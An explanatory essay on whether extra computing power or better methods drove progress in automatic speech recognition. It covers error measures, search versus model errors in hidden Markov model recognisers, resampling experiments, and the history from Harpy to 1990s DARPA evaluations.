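# Does more computing power speed up AI progress? The case of speech recognition

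## What does it mean to say that a faster computer only gets the wrong answer faster?

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts recorded speech into written text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a Bell Labs machine from 1952 that recognised the ten digits from a single speaker with 97 to 99% accuracy. People often cite speech recognition when they argue about what drives progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Some hold that progress comes mainly from computing power, meaning the number of arithmetic operations available to a program or the rate at which a machine performs them. Others credit better methods, and often say of speech recognition that a faster computer only gets the wrong answer faster.

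The remark appears in the first reply to *With all the data & CPU power available* (2016), a thread on the Straight Dope internet forum. The person who started the thread had a Samsung phone that got about 70% of words right at best, and wondered how this could be when computers beat chess grandmasters and won at the quiz show *Jeopardy*. The first person to reply wrote that speech recognition is a very difficult problem and that a better processor does not solve it: "it just gets you the wrong answer faster". Nobody has traced the saying to its first author.

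Other users of the forum disputed the complaint. One reported that an iPhone got at least 19 words in 20 right. In August of that year, Stanford News (2016) described an experiment in which speech recognition on a phone was three times as fast as typing on the screen, and more accurate. So the remark was already doubtful as a description of phones in 2016, though it could still be right about computing power.

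Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the point more generally in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that speed alone will not produce AI. A poorly designed algorithm is no better on a faster computer; "it just means you get the wrong answer more quickly". More data, Russell added, bring more opportunities for wrong answers. Russell wrote that faster machines had mainly shortened experiments, which let research move more quickly. Russell then drew a much broader conclusion: "It's not hardware that is holding AI back; it's software."

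The last statement goes well beyond the first. The first is about a single program that stays the same while the computer running it changes. The last is about what limits a whole field, in which people rewrite programs all the time and may write quite different ones when they have more computing power. Russell himself had allowed, on the previous page, that the raw power of quantum computers might get "unintelligent" algorithms past some of their barriers, if anyone could build large ones.

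### What a recogniser does, and how to measure it

A recogniser takes in a waveform, which is a list of measurements of the sound at a microphone. In the usual first step, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the program cuts the waveform into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. It then calculates how much energy each window has in each of about 80 frequency bands. Each window becomes a list of about 80 numbers, and ten seconds of speech become about a thousand lists. The recogniser outputs a string of letters or word fragments that make up the transcript.

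The standard measure of its mistakes is the *word error rate*. A scoring program lines up the transcript with what the speaker really said and counts the smallest number of changes that turn one into the other:

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose someone says "please move the Tuesday meeting to the small room upstairs", which is ten words, and the recogniser returns "please move the Thursday meeting to the small room". It has substituted one word and dropped another, so the word error rate is 2/10, or 20%. Inserted words also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%. In Jurafsky and Martin's example from a telephone call, a recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion in 13 words, a rate of 76.9%. Every word has the same weight, so the wrong day counts as one error, the same as a missing "the" would.

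A word error rate means little unless you know what kind of speech was tested. For systems from around 2023 and 2024, Jurafsky and Martin give error rates of 1.4% on clearly read English audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Accent also affects the error rate, and people simplify their speech when they know they are talking to a machine, so two forum users with the same phone could truthfully report very different results.

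Speed has its own measure, the *real-time factor*, which is the processing time divided by the length of the recording. A factor of 10 means ten seconds of work per second of speech. In a test reported in AnandTech's *Speech Recognition*, the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking took 15.7 minutes at its maximum-accuracy setting to process a recording of 8 minutes 11 seconds. Its real-time factor was about 1.9, so it could not have kept up with the speaker live. Recent papers usually print the inverse, called RTFx, so that higher is better. An RTFx of 5 means that the program processes audio five times as fast as real time. According to *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026), RTFx must stay above 1 for every chunk of sound in live use, or audio drops out.

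Speed and accuracy can vary independently, but faster systems are often less accurate. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognisers, with the open ones timed on the same type of graphics processor. As of March 2026, the most accurate system on short English recordings had an average word error rate of 5.42% and an RTFx of 525, enough to transcribe an hour of speech in about seven seconds. A system from the chip company NVIDIA, with an RTFx of 6,400, could transcribe the same hour in just over half a second, but its word error rate was 8.96%.

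### Three uses of extra computing power

A better processor can be used in at least three ways, with different effects on the error rate, but the remark allows for only one.

The simplest use of a faster computer is to run the same program in less time. The program performs the same arithmetic on the same recording and, rounding differences aside, produces the same transcript. The real-time factor falls, but the number of wrong words stays the same. In this case the remark is true by definition, though right answers also arrive faster. *NLE* (2026), a paper on a recogniser that corrects a draft transcript, shows how much speed can change while the model stays the same. For comparison, it includes a conventional system that writes its transcript a piece at a time and has a single average word error rate of 5.82%. That system's RTFx is 12 when it handles one recording at a time and 430, about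 36 times higher, when it handles 96 together and so keeps the processor busy.

The extra speed can still be useful. On a processor twice as fast, Dragon's 15.7 minutes would have become just under eight, and the maximum-accuracy setting would have kept up with the speaker it had fallen behind. Someone who had settled for a less accurate setting to dictate live could then have switched to the better one. The change of setting would have improved accuracy, and the faster processor would have made that change practical.

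A second use of more computing power is to search longer for an answer. A recogniser scores possible transcripts and is supposed to return the one with the highest score, but it cannot try them all. With a vocabulary of 60,000 words, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten words. Practical systems therefore pursue a small number of promising candidates and drop the rest, and more computing power lets them keep more candidates. Whether this lowers the error rate depends on why the answer was wrong. A longer search can fix a search error, where the program missed the transcript its own model scores highest, but not a model error, where the model scores a wrong transcript above the right one. One has to measure which kind is more common in a given recogniser.

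The third use of computing power is in training, before anyone speaks into the microphone. A modern recogniser's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model until its transcripts match those people have already made of a large collection of recordings. More computing power allows a larger model, more recordings, or both, which produces a different program that gives different answers. Russell's aside about data applies to a fixed program, which makes more mistakes in total when it has more recordings to transcribe, but not to training, where the recordings change the program. We cannot tell from the meaning of the words alone whether the changed program will make fewer mistakes. It might make far fewer, or it might stop improving after a while because its design cannot make use of the extra computing power or data.

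For longer search and for larger training runs, then, the remark is a prediction, and experiments can show it to be wrong.

### What counts as a bottleneck

Russell's sentence about hardware and software is a claim about a *bottleneck*, the input that would improve the result most if it were increased while the others stayed fixed. For a speech recogniser, the inputs include the computing power used for training, the computing power available for each answer, the supply of transcribed recordings, and the design of the model. In principle, one can test an input by increasing it alone and seeing whether the error falls.

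In an invented example, a recogniser has a word error rate of 20%. Doubling the time it spends on each answer lowers the rate to 19.5%, doubling the training computation on the same recordings lowers it to 19%, and doubling the number of recordings, with the training computation unchanged, lowers it to 16%. The recordings are the bottleneck. Doubling each input is only one way to compare them, though. If transcribed speech is expensive and processors are cheap, spending a fixed sum on processors might lower the error rate more than spending it on recordings.

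The answer also holds only for the system as it stands. If the same recogniser were given fifty times as many recordings, there might not be enough computing power to train on them all, and that would become the bottleneck. Inputs can be even more interdependent, so that a larger model and more data each help little alone but a great deal together. To interpret a finding that more computing power made no difference, one therefore needs to know what else stayed fixed. The finding could hold for every recogniser built to one design but not for recognisers built to the next.

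### Two opposed lessons

People have drawn two general lessons from speech recognition, and they contradict each other.

One view is that progress depended on methods. An early version appears in *Building Blocks for Speech*, a magazine article on neural networks, which are models made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections. The article said that even the most powerful supercomputer could not follow a conversation among several speakers over background noise, and that the hope lay in a new way of putting networks together. Robert Fortner argued in a 2010 essay, quoted in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, that adding data or computing power had made no difference. A later trade column, Speech Technology's *Get Speech Recognition Right the First Time but Quickly!*, attributed nearly all the improvements of the preceding decade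 to software, whether neural networks or better models of language. Microsoft's Bing Voice Search became both faster and more accurate after a change of method. When the service moved to deep neural networks, which stack many layers of units, its speed doubled and its word error rate improved by 15%.

The opposite lesson is that progress came from scale, meaning bigger models, more recordings, and the machines to process them. An undated Tech Monitor note, apparently from the late 1980s judging by its discussion of Intel's 80386 chip, reported a suggestion from the *Wall Street Journal* that brute force would beat elegant software. The idea was that, with enough stored speech to compare against, "a pretty dumb but very fast machine" would seem the same to users as a clever slow one. The note was wrong about the mechanism, because recognisers did not end up working by looking up stored speech.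 Jurafsky and Martin offer stronger support for the lesson. They write that researchers had neural networks for speech by about 1990, but large ones were too slow to train on the processors of the time. By 2013, for one family of networks, "all that mattered was to use a lot of data and enough layers", though a few other components also helped.

Much of the disagreement is over whether to count gains from neural networks as progress in software or in hardware. The trade column counts neural networks as software, which they are, but they were of limited use until machines could train them at large scale. In *Stuart J. Russell*, an interview with Martin Ford, Russell said the headlines about dictation accuracy demonstrated ideas from the late 1980s and early 1990s, to which engineers had since added large datasets, very large networks and the latest hardware. Yet Russell also expected the breakthroughs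 still missing from AI to "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". One can accept Russell's account of the past without sharing that expectation, since it implies that the ideas were available for some twenty years before the data and hardware made them work. Separating the contributions of software and hardware would require running the old methods on the new machines and the new methods on the old ones.

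## Why could a 1990s speech recogniser not compute its way out of its errors?

Nearly all speech recognisers of the 1990s used a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical model in which a chain of unseen states produces short slices of sound. How much a longer search could have helped them depends on what share of their mistakes were search errors rather than model errors.

### From sound to words

The recogniser first cut the recording into overlapping windows, much as current systems do. A new window started every 10 milliseconds, giving 100 for each second of speech. According to *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a 1990s review, the program kept about a dozen numbers per window to describe the overall shape of the sound's spectrum, and usually added others for how fast these were changing.

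The recogniser then used a hidden Markov model for each speech sound, such as the "ay" in *grey*. The model typically had three states, roughly the beginning, middle and end of the sound. Each state had a probability of staying for another slice, a probability of moving on, and a probability distribution over the slices it might emit. A slow speaker's "ay" stayed longer in each state. The program scored a route through the states by multiplying together the probability of each slice in its state and the probability of each stay or move along the way. The states are called "hidden" because the recording contains only the slices, which many routes could have produced.

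The "ay" in *grey* sounds different from the one in *whales* because it follows an "r" rather than a "w". Engineers therefore built a separate model for each sound with each pair of neighbours. According to the review, this change alone cut the word error rate by about half. Forty sounds give 64,000 combinations, though only a few thousand occur in practice. A pronunciation dictionary then joined the sound models into words.

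The recogniser also needed a *language model*, which gives the probability of a word sequence regardless of the sound. In the 1990s this was a table of how often pairs or triples of words occur together, usually compiled from millions of words. "The Senate passed the bill" and "the Senate past the bill" sound the same, so only the language model can distinguish them.

The recogniser combined the two parts in one rule:

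choose the words W that maximise P(sound | W) × P(W)^κ

Here P(sound | W) is the probability that the chain of sound models for W would emit the recorded slices, P(W) is the language model's probability, and κ is a weight. If both probabilities were correct, κ would be 1. In practice engineers set it much higher. Wegmann and Gillick (2010), then at the speech company Nuance, report in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* that they had routinely used 16 for recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*. They relate the weight to how much one distrusts the sound models, and 16 implies considerable distrust.

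Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities gives numbers too tiny to handle, so programs add their logarithms instead:

score(W) = log P(sound | W) + κ × log P(W)

The scores are usually negative, and higher is better, so −205 beats −210.

### How the program searches

The number of possible routes through the states grows exponentially with the length of the recording. The *Viterbi algorithm* finds the best route without trying them all. It moves through the recording one slice at a time and stores, for each state, only the score of the best route that ends there, with a note of the state before it. When the next slice arrives, it updates every state j as follows:

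best score in j now = highest value, over all states i that lead to j, of (best score in i one slice ago + log probability of moving from i to j) + log probability of the new slice in j

After the last slice, the program takes the highest-scoring state and follows the notes backwards to recover the route, which gives the words.

The algorithm can discard nearly every route and still be certain of finding the most probable one, because in a hidden Markov model what happens next depends only on the current state. Two routes that reach the same state at the same slice have the same possible continuations, so the less probable one can never become the more probable. The algorithm keeps only the better of the two, and its work grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of slices, which is far smaller than the number of routes. A language model over triples of words reduces this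 saving, because the program must keep routes separate whenever their last two words differ.

With a vocabulary of thousands of words, even this was too slow. The usual remedy was *beam search*, which the review credits to a 1976 work by Lowerre. At each slice, the program compares every surviving route with the current best and drops those that score worse by more than a fixed margin, the width of the beam. Unlike the Viterbi algorithm's own discarding, this risks losing the best route, because a route dropped at one slice might have recovered later.

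CMUSphinx's *The Incomplete Guide to Sphinx-3 Performance Tuning*, written for users of an open-source recogniser, illustrates how much arithmetic was involved. One of its models had 4,132 states, each with 64 bell curves over 39 numbers. Scoring one slice of speech against all of them takes more than ten million squared differences, and there are a hundred slices per second. The guide therefore recommends shortcuts that score only the likely states. In a sample log, the program spent 3.54 seconds of processor time on each second of speech, including 2.22 on the bell curves and 1.30 on the beam search. An average of 108 words remained candidates at each slice.

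The guide's advice is to start with a very wide beam and narrow it a bit, only as long as accuracy holds. Widening the beam of a recogniser tuned this way makes hardly any difference. If it still gets many words wrong, most of the mistakes must be caused by something other than a narrow beam.

### Two kinds of wrong answer

Two invented sentences show the difference. In the first, someone says "the mayor will meet the press". Over the whole recording, the right transcript would score −205, beating its rival, "the mare will meet the press", at −210. But the speaker slurs the second word, and at that point the right transcript is at −92 and the rival at −80. A beam of width 10 drops the right transcript because it is 12 behind. The language model would have given "mayor will" a better score than "mare will" a moment later, but the program has already dropped "mayor", so it returns "mare". This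 is called a *search error*. A faster computer could run a beam of width 15, which would keep both transcripts, and the program would return the right words.

In the second sentence, someone says "the company cut its prices", but this time the right transcript has a lower score (−210) than "the company cut its prizes" (−205). A search with a narrow beam might return either, but an exact search always returns "prizes", on any computer, because it has the higher score. This is a *model error*, which can be corrected only by changing the scores, for example with better sound models, more training data or a different weight κ.

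A European handbook on spoken language systems, EAGLES (1997), already drew this distinction. Its list of causes includes poor signal analysis, poor sound models, wrong entries in the pronunciation dictionary and a weak language model, which are all model errors in the sense used here. It lists search errors separately and notes that they disappear if the program evaluates more candidates. More search can even expose model errors, because a narrow beam sometimes drops a wrong transcript that would have scored highest. Some later machine translation systems get worse when they search more thoroughly.

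A tester can check whether a mistake is a search error by having the program score the correct transcript and comparing that score with the score of the transcript it returned. If the correct transcript scores higher, the search missed it. If it scores lower, even a perfect search would not have returned it.

### What a larger computing budget bought

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested speech recognisers every year for the defence research agency DARPA. Late in 1998, the laboratories transcribed about three hours of broadcast news in two categories. One had no limit on computing, and the other required processing to take less than ten times the length of the audio. The lowest word error rate was 13.5% without the limit and 16.1% with it, according to *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998). The previous year's best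 result had been 16.2%.

So the best unlimited system made about a sixth fewer errors than the best limited one. We can't tell from these figures how much of that difference was due to insufficient search, because the two winning systems may also have differed in their sound models, dictionaries and language models. A team with unlimited time could also run several models and combine their answers. The comparison with the previous year is even less reliable, because half of the test recordings came from a more recent period, and a 1998 processor could do more arithmetic in ten times real time than a 1997 one.

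Teams in the unlimited category could make their beams as wide as they liked, and had every reason to do so if it helped, but they still got 13.5% of words wrong. NIST did not sort these mistakes into search errors and model errors, but the teams could probably have removed few of them by letting the computer run longer.

Odell, Woodland and Hain (1999) describe a system from Cambridge University and the company Entropic with an error rate of 16.1%, which matched the best rate NIST reported for the limited category. Processing took 9.5 times the length of the audio on a single processor. Earlier Cambridge systems had aimed for accuracy with few constraints on computing, and the team had to rework the design to meet the limit.

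A comparison within one laboratory removes some of the uncertainty. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) describes the Cambridge system that won NIST's 2002 test on telephone conversations. The full system had a word error rate of 23.9% and ran at about 320 times real time, or more than five minutes of processing for each second of speech. Stopped after its third stage, it had a word error rate of 26.7% at 67 times real time. Almost five times the processing removed about a tenth of the errors. A stripped-down version reached 27.2% in less than ten times real time, but it ran on a different processor, so its speed is not exactly comparable.

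The extra processing improved the answers by running more models, not by widening the search. The third stage produced a network of plausible transcripts for each stretch of speech, and the later stages only rescored the candidates in that network. They used three sets of sound models, each in two versions, one that took account of one neighbouring sound on either side and one that took account of two. The best single set brought the error rate down to 25.4%, and a kind of weighted vote among all six outputs brought it to 23.9%.

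Better training of a single model could achieve as much without any extra time per answer. The Cambridge group trained the same sound models in two ways and compared them on a set of development recordings. The standard method, which makes the recorded speech as probable as possible, gave an error rate of 35.1%. Training the models to get as few speech sounds wrong as possible reduced it to 31.4%. Both versions needed the same computation for each answer, so the difference came from the numbers inside the model.

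### Speech rebuilt from shuffled slices

Wegmann and Gillick suspected that an assumption at the core of the hidden Markov model was at fault. Once the state is known, the model treats every slice as statistically independent of all the others, so the program can simply multiply the probabilities of the slices. But in real speech, two slices 10 milliseconds apart come from the same mouth in almost the same position, and their windows overlap. Everyone in the field knew that the assumption was false, but nobody knew how many errors it caused.

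To find out, the two researchers built a deliberately simple recogniser. They trained it on 66 hours of people reading *Wall Street Journal* sentences and tested it on about an hour of similar speech from 18 other speakers, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The recogniser had 1,500 distinct states, each of which used one bell curve for each of the 39 numbers describing a slice. Its language model used pairs of words. Its word error rate on the real test recordings was 18%.

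They then used the model to generate artificial speech. For each test sentence, they laid out the sequence of states and drew a random slice from the bell curves of each state in turn. This speech satisfied every assumption of the model, including independence. The recogniser transcribed it with an error rate of 0.2%, or 16 errors in about 9,000 words.

At first they mistakenly left the weight κ at its usual 16, and the error rate was 2.0%. The rate fell to 0.2% only when they set κ to 1, the correct value in probability theory when the sound models are right. The mistake was useful because it showed that the usual weight had been compensating for something in real speech that was missing from the artificial speech.

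A second difference is that artificial slices follow bell curves and real ones do not. If real slices did, the variance of the scores within a state would have been about 19.5, but the median variance in the real training recordings was 54.9. The low error rate on artificial speech could therefore have come from the bell curves rather than from independence.

To separate the two, Wegmann and Gillick adapted the *bootstrap*, a method from the statistician Bradley Efron that draws new samples from existing data. Their program first matched each real recording to its known transcript, which assigned every slice to a state, and then pooled the slices belonging to each state. To build a new utterance, the program went through the sequence of states and, for each position, drew a random slice from that state's pool and then put it back. Every slice in the result is real, and the states come in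 the right order, but neighbouring slices come from different moments and often from different people. The slices are therefore independent, but they still depart from the bell curves as much as ordinary speech does.

The recogniser had an error rate of 0.5% on this resampled speech, whether the urns held slices from the training or the test recordings. The wrong curves therefore added at most a few tenths of a percentage point to the error rate. Nearly all of the increase from 0.5% to 18% appeared when the slices were back in their original order.

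Wegmann and Gillick also ran experiments that mixed real and resampled slices. They divided each utterance into runs of consecutive slices with the same state, averaging 3.4 slices per run. They then changed the contents of every run in the same way and had the recogniser transcribe the result.

| Contents of each run | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Real slices, unchanged | 17.7% |
| First real slice, repeated to the end of the run | 23.8% |
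| Resampled slices | 0.6% |
| First resampled slice, repeated to the end of the run | 4.4% |
| First slice real, the rest resampled | 5.7% |
| First slice real, then one resampled slice repeated | 9.4% |

Using different slices throughout a run, instead of repeating the first one, removed 86% of the errors with resampled speech but only 26% with real speech. The later slices in a run of real speech therefore add little to the information in the first.

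The mixture of one real slice and several resampled ones gives a more surprising result. It differs from fully resampled speech only in the first slice of each run, fewer than a third of all slices, yet its error rate is 5.7% instead of 0.6%. These first slices belong to different states and are about 34 milliseconds apart on average, so the dependence in real speech extends well beyond adjacent slices. The correlation between the scores of the first slices of successive runs was between 0.53 and 0.64 for every speaker.

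### Why dependence causes errors

A calculation with invented numbers shows how correlation between slices can cause so many errors. Suppose the right word gains an average of 1 point per slice on its rival, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Over 36 slices, about a third of a second, its average lead is 36 points. If the slices are independent, their random variations partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is 3 × √36 = 18 points. The average lead is then two standard deviations, so the rival wins about 2% of the time.

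Now suppose that every pair of slices has a correlation of 0.5. The average lead is still 36, but the standard deviation of the total is 3 × √(36 + 36 × 35 × 0.5), or about 77, so the rival wins about 32% of the time. Longer words hardly help, because when chance favours the rival in some slices, it tends to favour the rival in the others too.

The recogniser adds up the scores as if all 36 slices were independent evidence, so it counts the sound far too heavily compared with the language model. The high weight κ restores some of the balance, but it is the same for the whole recording. A long vowel contributes many nearly identical slices and a short consonant only a few, so the vowel can still outweigh the consonant that distinguishes two words. The 1990s review also reports that adding numbers for how fast the spectrum was changing cut the error rate by about half. The original slices already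 contained that information, but the hidden Markov model could not make full use of it when it treated the slices one by one.

Wegmann and Gillick attribute the errors to the acoustic model because the dictionary, language model and search program were the same for real and resampled speech, and the sentences had the same words and the same number of slices. The result also weakens the rival explanation that recognisers failed because their language models were primitive. A simple table of word pairs was enough for 99.5% accuracy when the sound scores were reliable, though a better language model might still have made up for unreliable ones.

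The resampling experiments alone do not rule out search errors that occur only on real speech. When speech fits the model, the right route is usually far ahead, and even a narrow beam keeps it. On real speech the right route lags more often, so the beam could drop it. In a later study, *The Blame Game in Meeting Room ASR*, Parthasarathi, Chang and colleagues, including Wegmann, set a wide beam to avoid search errors. The recogniser still had an error rate of 44.7% on real meetings, compared with 1.4% on simulated ones.

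### Harder speech and larger models

*Don't multiply lightly* (Gillick, Gillick and Wegmann, 2011) started from fully simulated speech and replaced the simulated components one at a time with real ones, such as the real durations of the states. The independence assumptions again caused far more serious problems than any other mismatch. Parthasarathi and colleagues report that the earlier work covered telephone conversations as well as newspaper text. This matters because people speak more carefully when reading a newspaper aloud than in conversation, so a result from read speech alone might not hold more widely.

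In the meeting study, the error rate rose as longer stretches of speech kept their original dependence. Besides single slices, the researchers filled urns with longer pieces of real speech, each containing all the slices of one state, one speech sound or one word. Slices within a piece keep their original dependence, while separate pieces are independent of each other. With microphones close to the speakers, the error rate was 1.9% for single slices, 9.6% for whole states, 21.4% for speech sounds, 37.6% for words and 44.7% for the untouched recordings.

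The study also found a different fault when the team trained the recogniser on close microphones and tested it on distant ones. The error rate was 43.0% even on simulated speech with fully independent slices. The numbers that describe a slice change with the microphone's distance, so the recogniser was comparing them with the wrong curves. Adapting the models to the new recordings lowered the rate to 15.4%. A longer search would not have helped here either, because the scores were wrong.

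An earlier experiment had pointed to another cause, unmodelled pronunciation, which the researchers concluded was responsible for most of the errors. *Studies in Acoustic Training and Language Modeling Using Simulated Speech Data* (McAllaster and Gillick, 1999) reviews this work, which simulated telephone conversations. The error rate on real speech was about 48%. On artificial speech generated from the pronunciations in the recogniser's dictionary, it was between 4 and 11%, depending on whether the same model generated and recognised the speech. It rose to between 41 and 44% when the artificial speech used pronunciations that human listeners had noted down. In 72 minutes of conversation, speakers said the word *that* 328 times in 117 different ways, while the dictionary listed two.

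The two explanations overlap. If someone swallows the end of *that*, the change affects several slices together. Resampling breaks up this pattern because it takes each new slice from a different person's *that*. Varied pronunciation can therefore show up in the later experiments as dependence between slices. Under either explanation, the recogniser's formulas score the wrong transcript higher than the right one.

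The simplicity of Wegmann and Gillick's recogniser is a more serious limit. With ten bell curves per state instead of one, its error rate on real speech fell from 18% to 12%. Larger and more elaborate models brought it below 6%. All these models still assumed independent slices, so at least two thirds of the simple model's errors were avoidable without giving up that assumption. This is consistent with the resampling result, since an error can have two causes and disappear when either one does. But it means that computing power could reduce model errors too, if engineers used it for larger models.

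In a lecture on the SuperLectures website, Wegmann said that the same pattern appears with larger mixtures of bell curves, which suggests that it was not an accident of the simple model. Wegmann and Gillick also believed that the remaining error of about 5% on newspaper speech was due to dependence between slices, and that a single hidden Markov model with standard training could hardly do better. They did not test this by resampling with their best models. A hidden Markov model with enough states can imitate almost any such dependence, but it might need far too many states to be practical. Neural networks later offered another way to score neighbouring slices together.

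## What did faster computers do for speech recognition before 2010?

Speech recognisers improved in three ways before 2010, and published figures often don't separate them. They became faster, made fewer errors on the same kind of speech, and handled harder speech, with larger vocabularies, freer sentences or unfamiliar speakers. In 1976 a system called Harpy got 3% of words wrong, while the Cambridge system that won NIST's 2002 test got 23.9% wrong on a harder task. Harpy recognised spoken requests for documents in sentences that fitted a grammar fixed in advance, whereas the Cambridge system transcribed ordinary telephone conversations.

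### Harpy and the programme of 1971 to 1976

In 1971 a study group chaired by the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed five years of research on connected speech, in which words run together without pauses. DARPA paid for the work. Raj Reddy led one of the funded groups, at Carnegie Mellon University, and his paper *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists the program's unusually specific goals. A system had to accept many speakers and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, within a restricted grammar and task, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of requests. The study group also set a computing budget of about 300 million machine instructions per second of speech.

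Newell's group wanted recognisers to use far more knowledge, at six levels from the raw sound to the meaning of the sentence. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) reports that researchers thought using the higher levels might require breakthroughs in artificial intelligence.

Carnegie Mellon's first system, Hearsay-I, followed this plan in June 1972. Separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning wrote their guesses in a shared store, the "blackboard", where other modules could check them. When someone spoke chess moves, the meaning module rejected partial sentences that made no sense for the position on the board. Hearsay-I got 7% of words wrong on chess, for which its builders had trained it carefully. Over a wide range of tasks, it got 45% of words wrong and made a mistake in 69% of sentences.

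Dragon, which Baker demonstrated in April 1974, was the first connected-speech system to use a Markov model. It combined its knowledge of sounds, words and grammar in a single network and searched all the paths through it in parallel. Each path was one way of pronouncing one acceptable sentence. Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, which made it more accurate than Hearsay-I, but it was 5 to 10 times slower.

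Lowerre and Reddy then combined features of both in Harpy, which they demonstrated in September 1976. Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each step through the network before any sound arrives. It also introduced beam search. On a document retrieval task with 1,011 words, Harpy misunderstood 5% of requests and used about a tenth of the computation that the study group had allowed.

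Harpy met the goals within narrow limits. It compared sounds with templates made for each speaker, and its error rate on strings of spoken digits was 2%. The rate rose to 7% with general templates and 20 speakers, ten of them new, and to 11% over the telephone. Four years later, Harpy ran on cheaper hardware, but its task was no harder. *Words into action II* (Reddy, 1980) reported that it recognised 98% of words on a low-cost minicomputer, and still gave a restricted vocabulary and restricted sentences as the condition for success.

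### Did the statistical methods win by computing more?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) uses this programme as evidence that the methods that win in the long run are those that can use ever more computation, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He argues that building in human knowledge helps at first but later holds a system back. In his account of the 1970s competition, newer statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, which "did much more computation", beat special methods that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

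In the 1970s, Dragon computed more than Hearsay-I and made fewer mistakes, which fits the idea that more computing helps. But Harpy beat both systems, and it needed less arithmetic than Dragon's method would on the same network because its designers had removed the transition probabilities and pruned the search. Harpy also contained a lot of human knowledge, including a grammar, a pronunciation dictionary and rules for how sounds change where words meet.

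The comparison with Hearsay-II, the group's larger system, which kept different kinds of knowledge in separate modules, is worse for Sutton's argument. Hearsay-II took 2 to 20 times as long as Harpy and, with the same grammar, misunderstood about 16% of requests, so it used more computation and performed worse. Reddy drew almost the opposite lesson from Sutton's, calling the programme one of the few cases in AI where extra knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate.

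Sutton's account fits the following fifteen years much better. Only a handful of organisations used hidden Markov models before the mid-1980s. By 1993 dozens of laboratories did, after tests in a new DARPA programme had shown that the models were superior. Pieraccini, who began working on speech recognition in 1981, recalls in *The wick, the internet, and Andy Warhol* (2010) that researchers tried the knowledge-based approach very hard and "it always failed". He says the statistical "brute force" approach won because it was cheaper and more effective.

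It was cheaper partly because training replaced expert labour with machine time, which is the kind of trade Sutton has in mind. As *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* explains, the training program needed only recordings, their transcripts and a pronunciation dictionary. It found automatically where each speech sound began and ended, which took a lot of computing but little human work.

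Even so, the models retained knowledge of speech. For example, engineers modelled each sound separately for each context because they knew that speakers blend neighbouring sounds. Huang, Baker and Reddy write that engineers could express each of Newell's six levels, to a reasonable approximation, as a layer in one large hidden Markov model. The losing methods kept knowledge in separate modules and reasoned about it with rules. Huang, Baker and Reddy name the statistical framework as the main driver of the field's progress, supported by computing power and training data. The statistical methods needed computing power to win, but the 1970s results do not show that it was the deciding factor.

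### Real time on an ordinary workstation

Until shortly before 1993, experts thought that accurate, large-vocabulary speech recognition in real time would need special chips or several processors. By that year, software on a standard workstation could do it. Makhoul and Schwartz's *State of the Art* review gives two causes of about equal size. New search methods had made recognition at least 100 times faster with little or no loss of accuracy, and workstations had become about 100 times faster in a decade, for a combined speedup of about 10,000 times.

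Some of the extra speed went into larger vocabularies. A Silicon Graphics workstation could handle spoken questions about air travel in real time with a 2,000-word vocabulary. A Hewlett-Packard machine with about three times its power could take dictation from the *Wall Street Journal* with a 20,000-word vocabulary. The tasks were different, but Makhoul and Schwartz conclude that the computation required grew much more slowly than the vocabulary.

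Real-time systems were still less accurate than the best research systems, which took longer to run. Their error rates were typically less than twice those of the research systems, but the loss in accuracy was substantial.

In the DARPA programme, the word error rate had meanwhile fallen by a factor of five in five years. Makhoul and Schwartz credit shared collections of recordings, better sound models, better language models and a faster cycle of experiments. Faster computers helped most directly with the experiments, because a researcher could run a large one overnight and change the design the next morning, though better search also sped up the cycle.

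Commercial dictation shows how faster computers could make speech recognition more accurate. Baker later led the development of the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. According to Huang, Baker and Reddy, the company aimed for decades to produce the best recogniser that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. They say that its main advantage was a better balance of cost and performance rather than algorithms with a lower error rate. Under such a policy, each faster generation of desktops leaves room for a larger model or a more thorough search in the next version.

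### The dispute of 1993

Makhoul and Schwartz presented their results at a colloquium of the US National Academy of Sciences and described the arrival of real-time recognition on workstations as a "paradigm shift". Levinson, who introduced the session, disagreed sharply, arguing in *Speech Recognition Technology* that the phrase belongs to scientific revolutions and that speech recognition had seen only a series of technical improvements. Levinson attributed the ability to run in near real time on cheap hardware to microelectronics, which had advanced almost independently of speech research.

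This was only half right by Makhoul and Schwartz's figures, since better search had contributed as much speed as better machines. But Levinson's main complaint was that recognisers predicted words without dealing with meaning. He thought they were in the same position as Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy, which could predict the positions of planets more accurately than the first sun-centred models. Astronomers could always improve it by adding another circle to a planet's path, but it did not explain what forces moved the planets. Levinson thought a machine that could extract the meaning would get the words as a by-product.

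Levinson had asked the speakers how their best systems compared with people. The speakers and many participants thought that the systems made only about ten times as many errors as people, that systems as good as people would look much like the current ones, and that the technology was already commercially viable. Levinson rejected the first two claims. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Levinson said incremental work might be like climbing a tree to reach the moon, where the first steps go in the right direction but progress stops at the top of the tree. Levinson expected painfully slow improvement and a small market in the near term, then human-level recognition everywhere in 40 to 50 years, after a real change in the underlying science.

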